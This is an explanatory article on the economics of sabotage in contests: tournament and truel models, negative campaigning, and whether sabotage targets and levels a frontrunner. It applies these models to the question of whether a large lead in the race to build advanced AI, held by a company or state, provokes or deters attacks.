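# Sabotage of the Frontrunner in Unequal Contests, from Tournaments to the AI Race

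## Contests, leads and sabotage

In economics, a contest is a situation in which players spend resources they cannot recover in order to win a prize, as in elections, lawsuits, patent races, wars and football matches. In many contests, a player can gain either by performing better or by damaging a rival, which economists call sabotage. Models with three or more players often predict that players will sabotage the frontrunner, the one with the highest expected output. This prediction matters for the race to build advanced AI, where some companies and commentators want one side to hold a large lead so that it has time to make the technology safe. Such a lead might discourage rivals, but it might also provoke them to attack.

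A promotion at work has all the parts of a contest. Three engineers want the same team-leader post, and each works late for six months to impress the manager. One of them gets the post, but none of them can recover the time they spent. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) stresses that winners and losers alike forfeit what they put in. The late evenings are productive effort, meaning resources a player spends to raise its own output. The prize spread is the difference between what the winner gets and what a loser gets.

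### How effort turns into winning

A contest success function converts the players' efforts into each player's probability of winning. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) describes three standard forms. Here eᵢ is the effort of player i and pᵢ is its probability of winning.

- In a lottery contest, effort buys tickets: pᵢ = eᵢ / (e₁ + … + eₙ).
- In an all-pay auction, the highest effort wins for certain: pᵢ = 1 if eᵢ exceeds every other player's effort.
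- In a tournament with noisy output, luck Xᵢ blurs each player's effort and the highest output wins: yᵢ = eᵢ + Xᵢ, and pᵢ is the probability that yᵢ exceeds every other output.

Luck matters more in some of these contests than in others. A player who supplies a tenth of the total effort has a one-in-ten chance of winning a lottery contest but never wins an all-pay auction. Both belong to one family of contests, in which each player's effort in the lottery formula is raised to a power r. The lottery contest has r = 1, and the contest approaches the all-pay auction as r grows. At r = 0, effort has no effect on who wins.

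The tournament model comes from labour economics. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied firms that pay workers by rank instead of by output, and found that for risk-neutral workers the two schemes can produce the same efficient result. Economists have since applied the model well beyond employment. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies as competing for a commercial prize, with odds that depend on who arrives when. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on how much computing power each may put into research would lengthen that to 69 months.

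### The discouragement effect

The discouragement effect is the fall in effort when one player is far ahead and more effort would change the outcome little. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) describes it in a two-player lottery contest where ability multiplies effort, so a player with three times the other's ability gets three times as many tickets per unit of effort. Each player adds effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by one unit. Both reach that point when they spend ηR/(η + 1)², where η is the ratio of their abilities and R is the prize.

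In a contest for a prize of 100, two equal players spend 25 each. If one has three times the other's ability, each spends 18.75, and the stronger wins three times in four. At nine to one, each spends only 9, and the weaker player has one chance in ten of winning and an expected net gain of 1. The stronger player spends less because it can still keep good odds while doing so, and the weaker because each extra unit barely improves its odds.

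Theory offers few, if any, examples more favourable to the discouragement effect than this one. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) reviewed the common one-shot models and found no robust theoretical foundation for the effect in them. The lottery contest above, where both players cut back by the same amount, is a knife-edge case. In one tournament they describe, a wider gap in ability makes the weaker player work less and the stronger player work more, and total effort rises.

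The laboratory evidence is mixed too. March and Sahm ran their contest with 192 participants and an ability ratio of two to one, for which the formula predicts that both players exert 11 percent less effort than in an even contest. With a large prize at stake, the weaker players were discouraged, as the theory predicts, and cut their effort by 26.5 percent. The stronger players cut theirs by only 0.5 percent, although their opponents' lower effort gave them room to ease off.

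The theoretical case for discouragement is stronger in contests that run over several rounds. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that in a tug-of-war, where the first player to get a set number of wins ahead is the winner, a laggard gives up before the contest is over if the gap is large enough. The effect was weaker in the two-stage experiment of *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), where second-stage bids rose with small head starts and fell only with larger ones, and by less than the equilibrium predicts.

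This could make a large AI lead look safe. If distant rivals stop trying, the leader can slow down without losing its place, and its safety margin (the time it can spend on making AI safe without being overtaken) grows. The best-known public arguments for a lead rest more simply on its size. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that a leader can "cash in" part of a two-year lead for safety work, whereas a two-month lead leaves no margin. *2028* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, which would itself benefit from an American lead, calls for policies that would put the United States and its allies 12 to 24 months ahead of China, arguing in part that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip safety measures.

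Neither argument depends on the follower becoming discouraged. In the formal model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a lead provides time because a follower must first close the gap. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find an equilibrium between two AI companies in which the follower always develops at full speed. In this equilibrium, the leader develops to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or the follower catches up. The leader accepts losing some of its lead because a disaster would end both companies' profits.

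### What counts as sabotage

In the models above, players cannot interfere with a rival's work. Edward Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) added that possibility to tournament theory, defining sabotage as any costly action by one worker that harms another's output. Personnel managers said that a compressed pay scale kept the peace among workers, which puzzled Lazear because one would expect the better workers to resent it. He argued that basing pay on relative comparison gives workers a reason to be uncooperative, or worse. Narrowing the gap between winners and losers weakens that reason, and some narrowing is efficient for the firm even though it also weakens the incentive to work.

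*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) widens the definition from offices to contests in general. It defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning, done for the saboteur's material benefit. Its examples include Microsoft engineers who withheld information from colleagues because the company ranked them against each other, and an 1890s cash-register maker whose agents followed rival salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling their orders.

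The definition is too broad if read literally, because the players' chances of winning add up to one, so honest hard work also lowers everyone else's. Amegashie distinguishes sabotage from productive effort by whether it reduces rivals' ability to compete. An engineer who deletes a colleague's files has therefore committed sabotage, but one who simply writes better code than the colleague has not.

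Sabotage differs from punishment and spite in motive, because a saboteur expects to profit. People who punish are usually enforcing a norm or a sense of fairness, often without expecting to gain, and in some experiments participants pay to destroy another person's earnings and get nothing for it. Punishment and sabotage are harder to tell apart when powerful players write the norms themselves. Burma's military rulers treated the detention of Aung San Suu Kyi as a punishment, but Chowdhury and Gürtler count it as sabotage of a political rival.

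A competitor who falls behind in an AI race may respond by taking risks, which, unlike sabotage, doesn't require attacking a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, since it offered a chance to recover. The discouragement effect would instead suggest that they give up.

Cheating and sabotage overlap, but they are not the same. A runner who takes banned drugs is cheating but not sabotaging anyone, because he is only improving his own performance. A boxer who puts an irritant on his gloves to hurt his opponent's eyes, as some accuse Sonny Liston of doing against Muhammad Ali, is doing both. Negative campaigning in elections is usually legal, but economists still class it as sabotage.

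### The payoff with sabotage, and two questions

Sabotage adds one more thing for each player to choose. Let sᵢⱼ be the sabotage that player i directs at player j, and sᵢ the list of i's sabotage against all its rivals. Let w be what a loser gets and Δ the prize spread. In the version that Chowdhury and Gürtler give, player i's expected payoff is

πᵢ = w + pᵢ(e, s) · Δ − cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ)

Here pᵢ depends on everyone's effort e and sabotage s, and cᵢ is the combined cost of i's own effort and sabotage. That cost can include the work of carrying out and hiding the sabotage and the penalty for getting caught. If i sabotages j at all, i continues until the cost of one more unit equals the gain from it, which is Δ times the resulting rise in pᵢ.

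Who gets attacked is a separate question from how much attacking there is. A saboteur with several rivals compares what it would gain by weakening each of them, and the prize spread matters little to the comparison because it multiplies all the gains alike. (With only two players there is no choice of target, so the only question is which of them suffers more.) The amount of sabotage, and whether it grows or shrinks as a lead grows, depends on the prize, the cost of attack and the damage an attack can do. Even if every laggard regards the leader as the only rival worth attacking, they might all leave it alone because, as Chowdhury and Gürtler observe, sabotage makes no sense against a player who is already out of reach.

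A calculation based on March and Sahm's contest shows how open the second question is. The prize stays at 100 and both players' efforts stay at the levels worked out earlier, but the weaker player can now either halve the stronger player's ability or remove the stronger player from the contest.

| Ability ratio | Weaker player's chance of winning | Gain from halving the leader's ability | Gain from knocking the leader out |
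|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 16.7 | 50 |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 15.0 | 75 |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 8.2 | 90 |

As the lead grows, a limited attack becomes less worthwhile, while one that would knock the leader out of the contest becomes more so. Attacks also take resources, and leaders defend themselves and respond, so we can't predict sabotage from these figures alone. But they suggest that whether a large lead deters sabotage depends on what kind of sabotage is available.

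### Where evidence can come from

Theory can establish which assumptions make the leader the target and which make attacks more frequent as the gap widens, but not which assumptions hold in a given contest. Drugov and Ryvkin's results show how much the conclusions can depend on a modelling choice that seems harmless.

Experiments are good at isolating causes because the researcher sets abilities and costs and sees every act of sabotage, including those that a saboteur would hide outside the laboratory. The amount of sabotage they measure is less reliable. Chowdhury and colleagues report that participants in lottery contests regularly spend more than the equilibrium predicts, for reasons that may include mistakes and the joy of winning. Comparisons between treatments are therefore more reliable than the level of sabotage in any one of them. The stakes are also small. March and Sahm's participants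 received about €28 each.

Field studies observe people competing for real stakes, but sabotage is typically hidden and often illegal. Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies outside sport, where referees record fouls. One partial exception was a survey of Australian employees, who helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. Sport has clear rankings and thousands of repetitions, so it is well suited to studying who gets attacked. However, athletes face referees and penalties that rival states do not.

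For states, the nearest historical parallel is attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes. The stakes come closer to those of advanced AI, but there are few cases, and a government that considered an attack and decided against it may have left no public record. We can therefore learn more from this history about how attacks happen than about how often a lead provokes one.

Expert argument has to cover much of the rest, including the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Specialists can take account of data centres, chips and stolen models, which general contest theory leaves out. Their conclusions still depend on judgments about how a government would interpret a rival's lead, and laboratory experiments and studies of football offer little check on those judgments.

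## Why the leader is the target in one-shot models

The simplest model of how a saboteur chooses among several rivals is a gunfight among three people, which game theorists now call a truel. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace it to the economist Martin Shubik, who pointed out in 1954 that the best shot may not have the best chance of surviving, because the other two may both aim at that player.

In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral give an example in which player A never misses, B hits 80 percent of the time and C hits half the time. A randomly chosen survivor picks a target and fires, and this repeats until only one player remains.

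Once two players remain, each wins with a probability equal to its own accuracy divided by the sum of the two accuracies. While all three remain, each should therefore shoot at the opponent it would be less likely to beat in a final duel. C would beat B 38 percent of the time but A only 33 percent, so C should shoot at A. B should also shoot at A, because it would beat C 62 percent of the time but A only 44 percent. A would beat C more often than it would beat B, so A should shoot at B.

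| | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks targets at random | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Everyone aims at the strongest opponent | 29% | 35% | 36% |

The best shot drops from first place to last. This is an equilibrium, because no player can improve its chances by switching targets alone.

A leader with a large enough advantage remains the favourite when both rivals aim at it. If B hit only 20 percent of the time and C only 10 percent, both would still aim at A, but A would win about 70 percent of the time. Amengual and Toral found that A is the favourite over most combinations of B's and C's accuracy. Larger fights are harder on the leader because all the other players aim at it. In Amengual and Toral's simulations with four players, the best shots tended to die first. They also describe a version in which players fire in a fixed order, starting with the worst shot. In that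 version, C sometimes does best to fire into the air and let A and B fight, so a player who regards A as the main threat may still choose not to attack.

### Adding productive effort

A gunfighter can only attack, whereas most contestants can also work. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, gave at least three players both options in a tournament for a single promotion. Player i's output is

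yᵢ = h(eᵢ) − Σⱼ d(sⱼᵢ) + Xᵢ

Here h turns i's productive effort into output, d turns the sabotage that each rival j directs at i into lost output, and Xᵢ is luck, drawn independently for each player from the same distribution. Players choose their effort and sabotage simultaneously, and the highest output wins. Players may differ in how hard they find work and sabotage, but each player finds every rival equally hard to attack. So if the leader is the best target, it is not because the leader is easier to attack.

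Chowdhury and Gürtler observe that if C is sure A will outperform B, C can win only by beating A, so any sabotage aimed at B is wasted. Münster's Lemma 1 extends this to contests where luck could put either rival on top. Suppose A has a higher expected output than B, and C is deciding which of them to attack. Let a be C's expected output minus A's, and b be C's expected output minus B's, so a is less than b. Fix C's luck at some value x.

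1. C beats A if A's luck falls below a + x, which happens with probability F(a + x). Likewise, C beats B with probability F(b + x).
2. Destroying a small unit of A's output raises C's chance of beating A by f(a + x), where f is the rate at which F rises.
3. Beating A is useful only if C beats B as well, so the gain from hitting A is f(a + x) · F(b + x).
4. By the same reasoning, the gain from hitting B is f(b + x) · F(a + x).
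5. Dividing both gains by F(a + x) · F(b + x) leaves a comparison between f/F at a + x and f/F at b + x. Since a is less than b, hitting A pays more if f/F falls as its argument rises.
6. If that is true for every value of C's luck, it is also true on average.

C will probably beat B anyway, so A is more likely to stand between C and the prize. A unit of damage might still do more to change the result against B than against A. Münster rules this out by assuming that F is strictly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of F bends downwards throughout. The slope of that logarithm is f/F, so f/F decreases throughout, as step 5 requires. Most distributions economists use, including the normal, satisfy this assumption.

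The result can fail when luck is fat-tailed. Under the Cauchy distribution, for example, players occasionally have extremely good or bad luck. A laggard then beats a very distant leader mainly when one of them has such luck, and a little sabotage hardly raises the chance of that win. The laggard can gain more by sabotaging a closer rival.

The Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail, is a convenient log-concave case. When luck follows this distribution, player i's gain from destroying a little of j's output is proportional to pᵢ × pⱼ, the product of their chances of winning. Suppose A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 percent chances of winning, and one of them can destroy a small amount of a rival's output, equal to about a seventh of A's expected lead over B.

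| Saboteur | Gain from hitting the stronger rival | Gain from hitting the weaker rival |
|---|---|---|
| A (60%) | 1.8 points, against B | 0.6 points, against C |
| B (30%) | 1.8 points, against A | 0.3 points, against C |
| C (10%) | 0.6 points, against A | 0.3 points, against B |

Both laggards should attack A, and A should attack B. If A pulls further ahead, so that the chances become 90, 8 and 2 percent, A becomes an even clearer target for C, who now gains more than ten times as much by hitting A as by hitting B. But C's gain from the same amount of damage to A falls by more than two-thirds. A bigger lead therefore concentrates small attacks on the leader but makes them less worthwhile, as in the earlier two-player calculation.

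Münster's Proposition 1 uses the lemma to show that, in equilibrium, if one rival has a higher expected output than another, every other player directs at least as much sabotage at the stronger one, and strictly more if it attacks either of them. A player who spread its sabotage evenly could do better by shifting some of it towards the stronger rival, until further attacks on that rival became too costly or did too little damage. Expected output here includes the damage from sabotage, so the stronger rival is the one still ahead after the attacks. Sabotage narrows the gap between rivals, and in a special case closes it. The result also holds in corner equilibria, such as one in which a player is so much better than the rest that they all attack only that player.

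### Relative ability and easy victims

Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also found that more able members of an organisation attract more attacks, but in his model the members who suffer more are those who are good at producing compared with how good they are at sabotage. In Münster's model, high productive ability draws attacks regardless of a player's skill at sabotage, at least when damage is proportional to sabotage and every player attacks every rival.

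The models differ in how damage accumulates. Münster's adds up the harm from each attacker. In Chen's, each extra attack on the same person does less harm than the one before, as when two colleagues delete the same file. Chen's players also divide their effort between work and sabotage, and find an hour of either equally burdensome. Someone with a comparative advantage in production therefore sabotages rivals less but still suffers everyone else's sabotage. A mediocre engineer who is superb at sabotage can do a great deal of harm and receive little.

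Münster notes that, as a result, the player with the highest expected output in Chen's model need not suffer the most sabotage. When all players are equally good at sabotage, the more productive player suffers more in both models. So Proposition 1 is most likely to hold where attackers have similar skills and do separate kinds of damage.

Münster also considers "easy victims", who lose more output than others from the same amount of sabotage. A new employee, for instance, relies on colleagues to learn the job, so withholding help does more harm. If every player attacks every rival, the easier victim always has the lower chance of winning, regardless of ability.

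With Gumbel luck and damage proportional to sabotage, a saboteur's gain depends on the target's chance of winning multiplied by its vulnerability. In the example above, A was twice as likely to win as B, so C would switch to attacking B if B were more than twice as easy to damage as A. A leader with good defences may escape attack even though it is the most dangerous rival.

Münster connects the two motives with research on workplace bullying. Some studies describe victims as unusually conscientious and achievement-oriented, while others describe them as unassertive and poor at handling conflict. Psychologists often attribute the bullying of overachievers to group norms, whereas Münster attributes it to the threat overachievers pose to their colleagues' chances of promotion. The model fits both kinds of victim, but this is weak support because the studies don't show that the bullies were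 competing for anything.

In team contests the prediction can reverse, because the best way to hurt a strong team may be to sabotage its weakest members. Amegashie describes a model by Oliver Gürtler in which each team directs all its sabotage at the other side's least able members. Each person's work has diminishing returns, so an additional unit of work from a member who contributes little adds more than one from a star. The members' efforts also complement one another, so a weak member's work is worth more when the others contribute a lot.

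### Why sabotage fades as contestants multiply

An attack on the leader also helps everyone else competing for the prize. In the Gumbel example, C's attack cut A's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points. C gained only 0.6 points, while B gained the other 1.8 without spending anything on the attack or risking getting caught.

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, identified this positive externality in lobbying, where an interest group can either promote its own cause or damage a particular rival's. He concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, because a group keeps the whole benefit of improving its own case but shares the benefit of weakening a rival with all the others, and each share shrinks as the field grows. Amegashie adds that this can overturn a standard result in contest theory, that more contestants means more total effort, because sabotage may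 fall as productive effort rises.

The disadvantage of sabotage is easy to calculate when only differences in output matter. Adding a unit to one's own output is then as good as taking a unit from every rival at once. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) derives this relationship for three players. Among three equal players, destroying a unit of one rival's output is worth half as much as producing one more unit, and among ten it is worth a ninth as much. For sabotage to be as worthwhile as honest work, destroying a unit must take correspondingly less effort than producing one.

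Münster expects sabotage to be most likely to disappear altogether when there are many contestants and even the first unit of sabotage is costly. Every laggard may then agree that the leader is the right target but wait for another laggard to attack. If the first unit costs almost nothing, as a little unhelpfulness in an office might, some sabotage will remain.

### Attacks on frontrunners in elections

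Election candidates face a similar choice between promoting themselves and attacking a particular opponent. Skaperdas and Grofman (1995), in *Modeling Negative Campaigning*, studied elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins. In their model of a three-candidate race, nobody attacks the weaker of their two opponents, so any negative campaigning is either by or against the frontrunner. A candidate who trails by a wide margin and acts mainly as a spoiler campaigns only positively. According to Glazer (1998), in *Strategic Positioning and Campaigning*, Skaperdas and Grofman noted that the race resembles a three-way duel.

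Glazer found it unrealistic that their model would let an extreme party grow almost as large as a major party without being attacked. He argued that parties should target the voters they can most easily win over, not simply the rival with the most votes. In his model, campaigning works better on voters whose views are close to the party's own. The choice of target then depends partly on how easily a rival's supporters will switch, much as it depends on a rival's vulnerability in Münster's account of easy victims. A party may ignore even a large rival if it has little hope of attracting that rival's voters.

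Richman (2020) challenged Skaperdas and Grofman more directly in *Victory by the Weakest*, with a model in which the third-placed candidate may attack and may also win. Each candidate has an advertising budget that can raise their own support or lower one opponent's. Suppose support stands at 36, 34 and 30, the budgets can move support by 20, 18 and 10 points respectively, and attacking does not harm the attacker. If the top two attack each other while the third campaigns positively, the leader falls to 18, the runner-up falls to 14, and the third candidate wins with 40.

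Neither of the top two can win by changing only its own strategy. If the frontrunner campaigns positively, it reaches only 38. If it attacks the third candidate, the second candidate wins because it is no longer under attack. Richman also finds conditions under which the third candidate does best by joining the attack on the frontrunner, contrary to Skaperdas and Grofman's conclusion about trailing candidates. But in every equilibrium he sets out in which the third candidate wins, the attacks still target the top two.

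### Known abilities, no retaliation and a single prize

To aim at the strongest rival, a saboteur has to know who that is. Münster assumes that the players know each other's costs, which he considers reasonable for people who work closely together. Contestants who rarely meet are less able to pick out the strongest, so he suggests that a firm can protect its best workers by keeping candidates for promotion apart. Where ability is hard to observe, saboteurs may instead attack a player who only looks strong.

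The models also exclude retaliation. Münster's players choose simultaneously, so a leader cannot respond to an attack or deter one by threatening to respond. This matters because the leader often has as much reason to attack as its rivals do. In the Gumbel example, A gains as much by hitting B as B gains by hitting A. If A could retaliate, B might prefer to leave A alone, or to attack C, who can do less in return. Contests with several rounds allow retaliation and also give players a reason to hide their strength early on.

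The assumption of a single prize turns out to matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues studied three contestants competing for first, second and third prizes. Let ΔW₁ be the gap between the first and second prizes, and ΔW₂ the gap between the second and third. A player's expected prize is then

W₂ + ΔW₁ · P(first) − ΔW₂ · P(last)

In a winner-take-all contest, ΔW₂ is zero, so only finishing first counts and each player does best to sabotage the stronger of its two rivals. If the first two prizes are equal, as when a firm will dismiss the worst of its three engineers, ΔW₁ is zero and each player wants only to avoid coming last. Sabotaging the weaker rival is then more effective, provided that the distribution of luck meets a condition that mirrors the one in Münster's lemma. When both prize gaps are positive, the better target depends on their relative size and on the shape of the distribution.

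The Gumbel example can also be reversed. Suppose A, B and C finish last with probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent, and luck follows a Gumbel distribution flipped so that its longer tail is on the low side. B then gains six times as much by sabotaging C as by sabotaging A, because C is the player most likely to finish last in B's place. Huang and colleagues conclude that splitting the prize money can help a firm promote the right people, since it shifts sabotage from the ablest contestants towards the weakest.

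## Whether sabotage levels the field and revives the race

When every laggard sabotages the leader, the leader's advantage shrinks and the players' chances of winning become more equal. This levelling effect would reduce any safety margin that the lead had provided. It could also undo the discouragement effect, since laggards have more reason to work when the contest is close.

### When everyone ends up with the same chance

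In Münster's model, sabotage can completely erase the leader's advantage. His Proposition 2 shows that all n players win with probability 1/n, however much they differ in ability, in any interior equilibrium, where every player sabotages every rival at least a little. The result assumes that damage is proportional to sabotage and that a player's costs depend on its total amount of sabotage, not on whom it attacks.

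To prove this, suppose A had a better chance of winning than B, and C were attacking both. C could move a little of its sabotage from B to A without any extra effort. This would raise C's chance of winning, because damage to the stronger rival is worth more, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, then, A and B must have equal chances. By the same argument, because A attacks both B and C, those two must also have equal chances, so all three do. Münster shows that the players' chances are equal even if only two of them attack all their rivals.

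In Münster's worked example, effort e and total sabotage s cost a player γ(e² + s²)/2, where γ is higher for less able players. Suppose γ is 1 for the leader and 1.25 for each of two rivals. Let K be the prize multiplied by the increase in a player's chance of winning from one more unit of output, when all players are equally likely to win. Each player produces output until the next unit costs K, so the leader produces K and each rival produces 0.8K. Destroying a unit of one rival's output raises a player's chance of winning by half as much as producing a unit, so the leader carries out 0.5K of sabotage in total and each rival 0.4K.

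That makes 1.3K of sabotage altogether. For everyone to finish level, the leader must suffer 0.2K more of it than each rival.

| | Leader | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Output before sabotage | K | 0.8K |
| Sabotage carried out | 0.5K | 0.4K |
| Sabotage suffered | 0.567K | 0.367K |
| Expected output after sabotage | 0.433K | 0.433K |

If the leader treats its rivals alike and they behave alike, each rival directs 0.283K of sabotage at the leader and 0.117K at the other rival. The model determines only the total sabotage that each player inflicts and suffers, so other equilibria divide the attacks differently. An outsider who sees the two rivals attacking each other cannot conclude that the leader is suffering little sabotage.

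### How large a lead can sabotage erase?

As the rivals' costs rise, they can keep the contest level only by directing more of their sabotage at the leader and less at each other. When their costs reach 1.6 times the leader's, all their sabotage is aimed at the leader. Beyond that point the contest has a corner equilibrium, in which this is still true but the leader stays ahead. The limit is higher in a contest with two strong players and one weak one, where the weak player's costs can reach 2.5 times the others' before equal chances become impossible.

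These limits assume that a less able player is worse at both work and sabotage. If the two rivals were worse only at work, the same reasoning would put the limit at 4 instead of 1.6. Rivals who are far less productive than the leader might still erase its advantage if they are good enough at sabotage.

To see what happens on either side of the limit, suppose luck follows the Gumbel distribution with a scale of 1 and the prize is worth 8. The costs are again those of Münster's example, with one leader and two equal rivals.

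| Rivals' costs relative to the leader's | Leader's chance without sabotage | Leader's chance with sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 54% | 33% |
| 1.6 | 60% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% |
| 4 | 68% | 68% |
| 8 | 70% | 73% |

Sabotage eliminates a moderate lead, reduces a larger one, and increases a very large one. At a cost ratio of 4, each of the two rivals sabotages a quarter as much as the leader, which divides its attacks equally between them. The leader and each rival therefore suffer the same damage, half of what the leader inflicts in total. At higher ratios, the leader damages each rival more than the two together damage the leader. Münster cautions that sabotage need not make chances more equal, for example when equally productive players differ greatly in how much they sabotage.

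Exact equality also depends on his other assumptions. It does not arise in Chen's model, where successive attacks on the same person overlap, or in contests where some players are easier to sabotage than others. Huang and colleagues associate it with winner-take-all contests, because splitting the prize money shifts sabotage towards weaker players.

Proposition 2 is therefore best read as an extreme case. Münster's Corollary 1 is more robust, since it also covers corner equilibria. If player A would be ahead of player B counting only their own work and their attacks on each other, the other players destroy at least as much of A's output as of B's, but not enough to put B ahead.

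### Two-player contests

The proof of equal chances needs a third player, who evens out the other two by choosing between them. With only two players, nobody can redirect an attack. A simple version of the model shows what sabotage does instead. Let player i's output be

yᵢ = eᵢ − bᵢsⱼ + Xᵢ

where bᵢ is i's vulnerability, the output it loses to each unit of j's sabotage. Effort costs cᵢeᵢ²/2 and sabotage costs kᵢsᵢ²/2.

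1. A unit added to player 1's output changes the gap between the players as much as a unit taken from player 2's. Both players therefore gain the same amount, K, from moving the gap one unit in their own favour.
2. Player 1 works until its next unit of effort costs K, which gives e₁ = K/c₁. Likewise, e₂ = K/c₂.
3. A unit of sabotage by player 1 destroys b₂ units of player 2's output and so is worth b₂K. Player 1 therefore chooses s₁ = b₂K/k₁, which costs player 2 a total of b₂²K/k₁.
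4. By the same steps, player 1 loses b₁²K/k₂.

The expected gap between player 1 and player 2 is then

K × [(1/c₁ − 1/c₂) + (b₂²/k₁ − b₁²/k₂)]

The first pair of terms is player 1's advantage in production, and the second is its advantage in sabotage. If the players are equally good at sabotage and equally vulnerable to it, the second pair cancels out. Both then waste resources on attacks, and the leader's chance of winning is the same as if sabotage were impossible. Sabotage narrows a two-sided race only if the laggard is better at it or the leader is more vulnerable.

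Suppose work and sabotage each have a cost of 1 for the leader and 1.25 for the laggard. Sabotage erased the leader's advantage in the three-player example, but with two players it doubles the term in square brackets, because the leader is also better at sabotage. If luck follows a Gumbel distribution with scale 1 and the prize is 4, sabotage raises the leader's chance of winning from 55 to 60 percent.

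Differences in vulnerability can easily outweigh an advantage of this size. If the laggard were worse only at production, a leader about 10 percent more vulnerable than the laggard would lose its whole advantage. Vulnerability is squared in the formula because it makes each attack more damaging and also encourages the rival to attack more.

The laggard may also have a reason to specialise in sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a two-player model by Deutscher and colleagues in which the abler player suffers more sabotage. The weaker player gets less from honest work, so it works less and, because work and sabotage are substitutes in this model, sabotages more.

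The models so far subtract a fixed amount of output for each unit of sabotage. Sabotage may instead remove a proportion of output. For example, a productive factory loses more output than an unproductive one when a power cut stops work for a day. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) analysed a two-player contest of this kind in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*. They found that sabotage can be greater when the players are closer in productivity, and that the more productive player does not necessarily suffer more attacks.

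The lottery contest shows why this can happen. Cutting the other player's output by 1 percent improves either player's odds by about 1 percent, so the leader and the laggard gain equally from an attack. As with the limited attacks considered earlier, both gain less as the gap widens. If sabotage also takes them the same effort, their attacks cancel out. The case for levelling is therefore much weaker with two players than with three or more.

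### Does a closer contest bring back effort?

Leveling the field may revive effort, but contestants may try less hard if they expect sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude from their survey that the possibility of sabotage reduces productive effort. In the models, that conclusion holds only under some assumptions about costs.

Münster's three-player example is a favourable case for revival because sabotage does not make work more costly. With rivals' costs of 1.25, Gumbel-distributed luck and a prize of 8, allowing sabotage raises each rival's chance of winning from 23 to 33 percent, so each rival works about 25 percent more. The leader works about 10 percent less. Total effort rises by 9 percent, but sabotage destroys so much that the remaining output is 46 percent lower than in a contest without it.

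The outcome changes if sabotage and work draw on the same resources. Amegashie's 2013 survey describes a contest between two equal players in which how tired each gets depends on their total hours of work and sabotage, and an hour of either is equally useful for winning. The prize determines each player's total hours, so every hour of sabotage replaces an hour of work. A firm whose best engineers spend their days attacking a rival faces something like this trade-off.

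Higher stakes can increase sabotage without increasing effort. Amegashie (2012), in *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests*, modeled a contest in which players first choose sabotage, which makes effort harder for the other player, and then choose their own effort. Effort rises with the prize up to a threshold, above which a larger prize increases only sabotage.

A two-player lottery contest reproduces the pattern. Effort initially costs 1 per unit. A unit of sabotage costs k and raises the rival's cost per unit of effort by 1.

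1. If both players face a unit cost of c, each exerts Δ/(4c) units of effort, where Δ is the prize.
2. Starting from equal costs, raising the rival's unit cost a little is worth Δ/(4c) per unit of sabotage. At the initial cost of 1, this exceeds k only if the prize is greater than 4k.
3. With a larger prize, both players sabotage until Δ/(4c) has fallen to k. That is also the formula for effort, so effort stays at k however large the prize becomes.

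If k is 10, the threshold is a prize of 40, at which each player exerts 10 units of effort. With a prize of 100, each would exert 25 units if sabotage were impossible. If sabotage is possible, each still exerts 10 units, but at 2.5 times the original unit cost. Each player's expected net gain is 10 at either prize, so the extra 60 is spent entirely on sabotage and the higher cost of the same effort.

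Klunover (2020), in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In his model, two equally able players compete, and some players refuse on principle to sabotage. Sabotage subtracts from the victim's output. Work costs 1 per unit, while each further unit of sabotage costs more than the last. Destroying a unit of the other player's output is worth as much as producing one, so a saboteur continues until the next unit of sabotage costs 1. The amount of sabotage therefore does not depend on the prize. The victim expects the attack and produces exactly enough extra output to replace what it will lose.

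In one of his examples, the prize is 80 and the saboteur destroys 2 units of output. A player who refuses to sabotage puts in 22 units of effort instead of 20 and still wins half the time, so the saboteur spends resources on the attack without gaining an advantage.

Klunover uses this to explain how people who refuse to sabotage might get ahead. In the model, four players compete in two semi-finals, each between a saboteur and a player who refuses to sabotage, and the winners meet in a final. Reaching the final against any given opponent is worth more to the player who refuses, because that player will put nothing into sabotage there. That player therefore tries harder in the semi-final and wins it 53 percent of the time.

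Amegashie's and Klunover's models differ in whether the victim can make up the loss at the same price per unit of work. A company whose files have been deleted might redo the work, which is closer to Klunover's case. If it has lost specialised staff or equipment, every later unit of work may cost more, as in Amegashie's. Even in Klunover's model, the victim recovers fully only if it can buy more work without the price rising, which is hard to assume when skilled people or computing power are scarce. Team contests are a further exception, where *Sabotage in team contests* (Doğan, Keskin and Sağlam, 2019) found that the prospect of sabotage does not discourage some team members at all.

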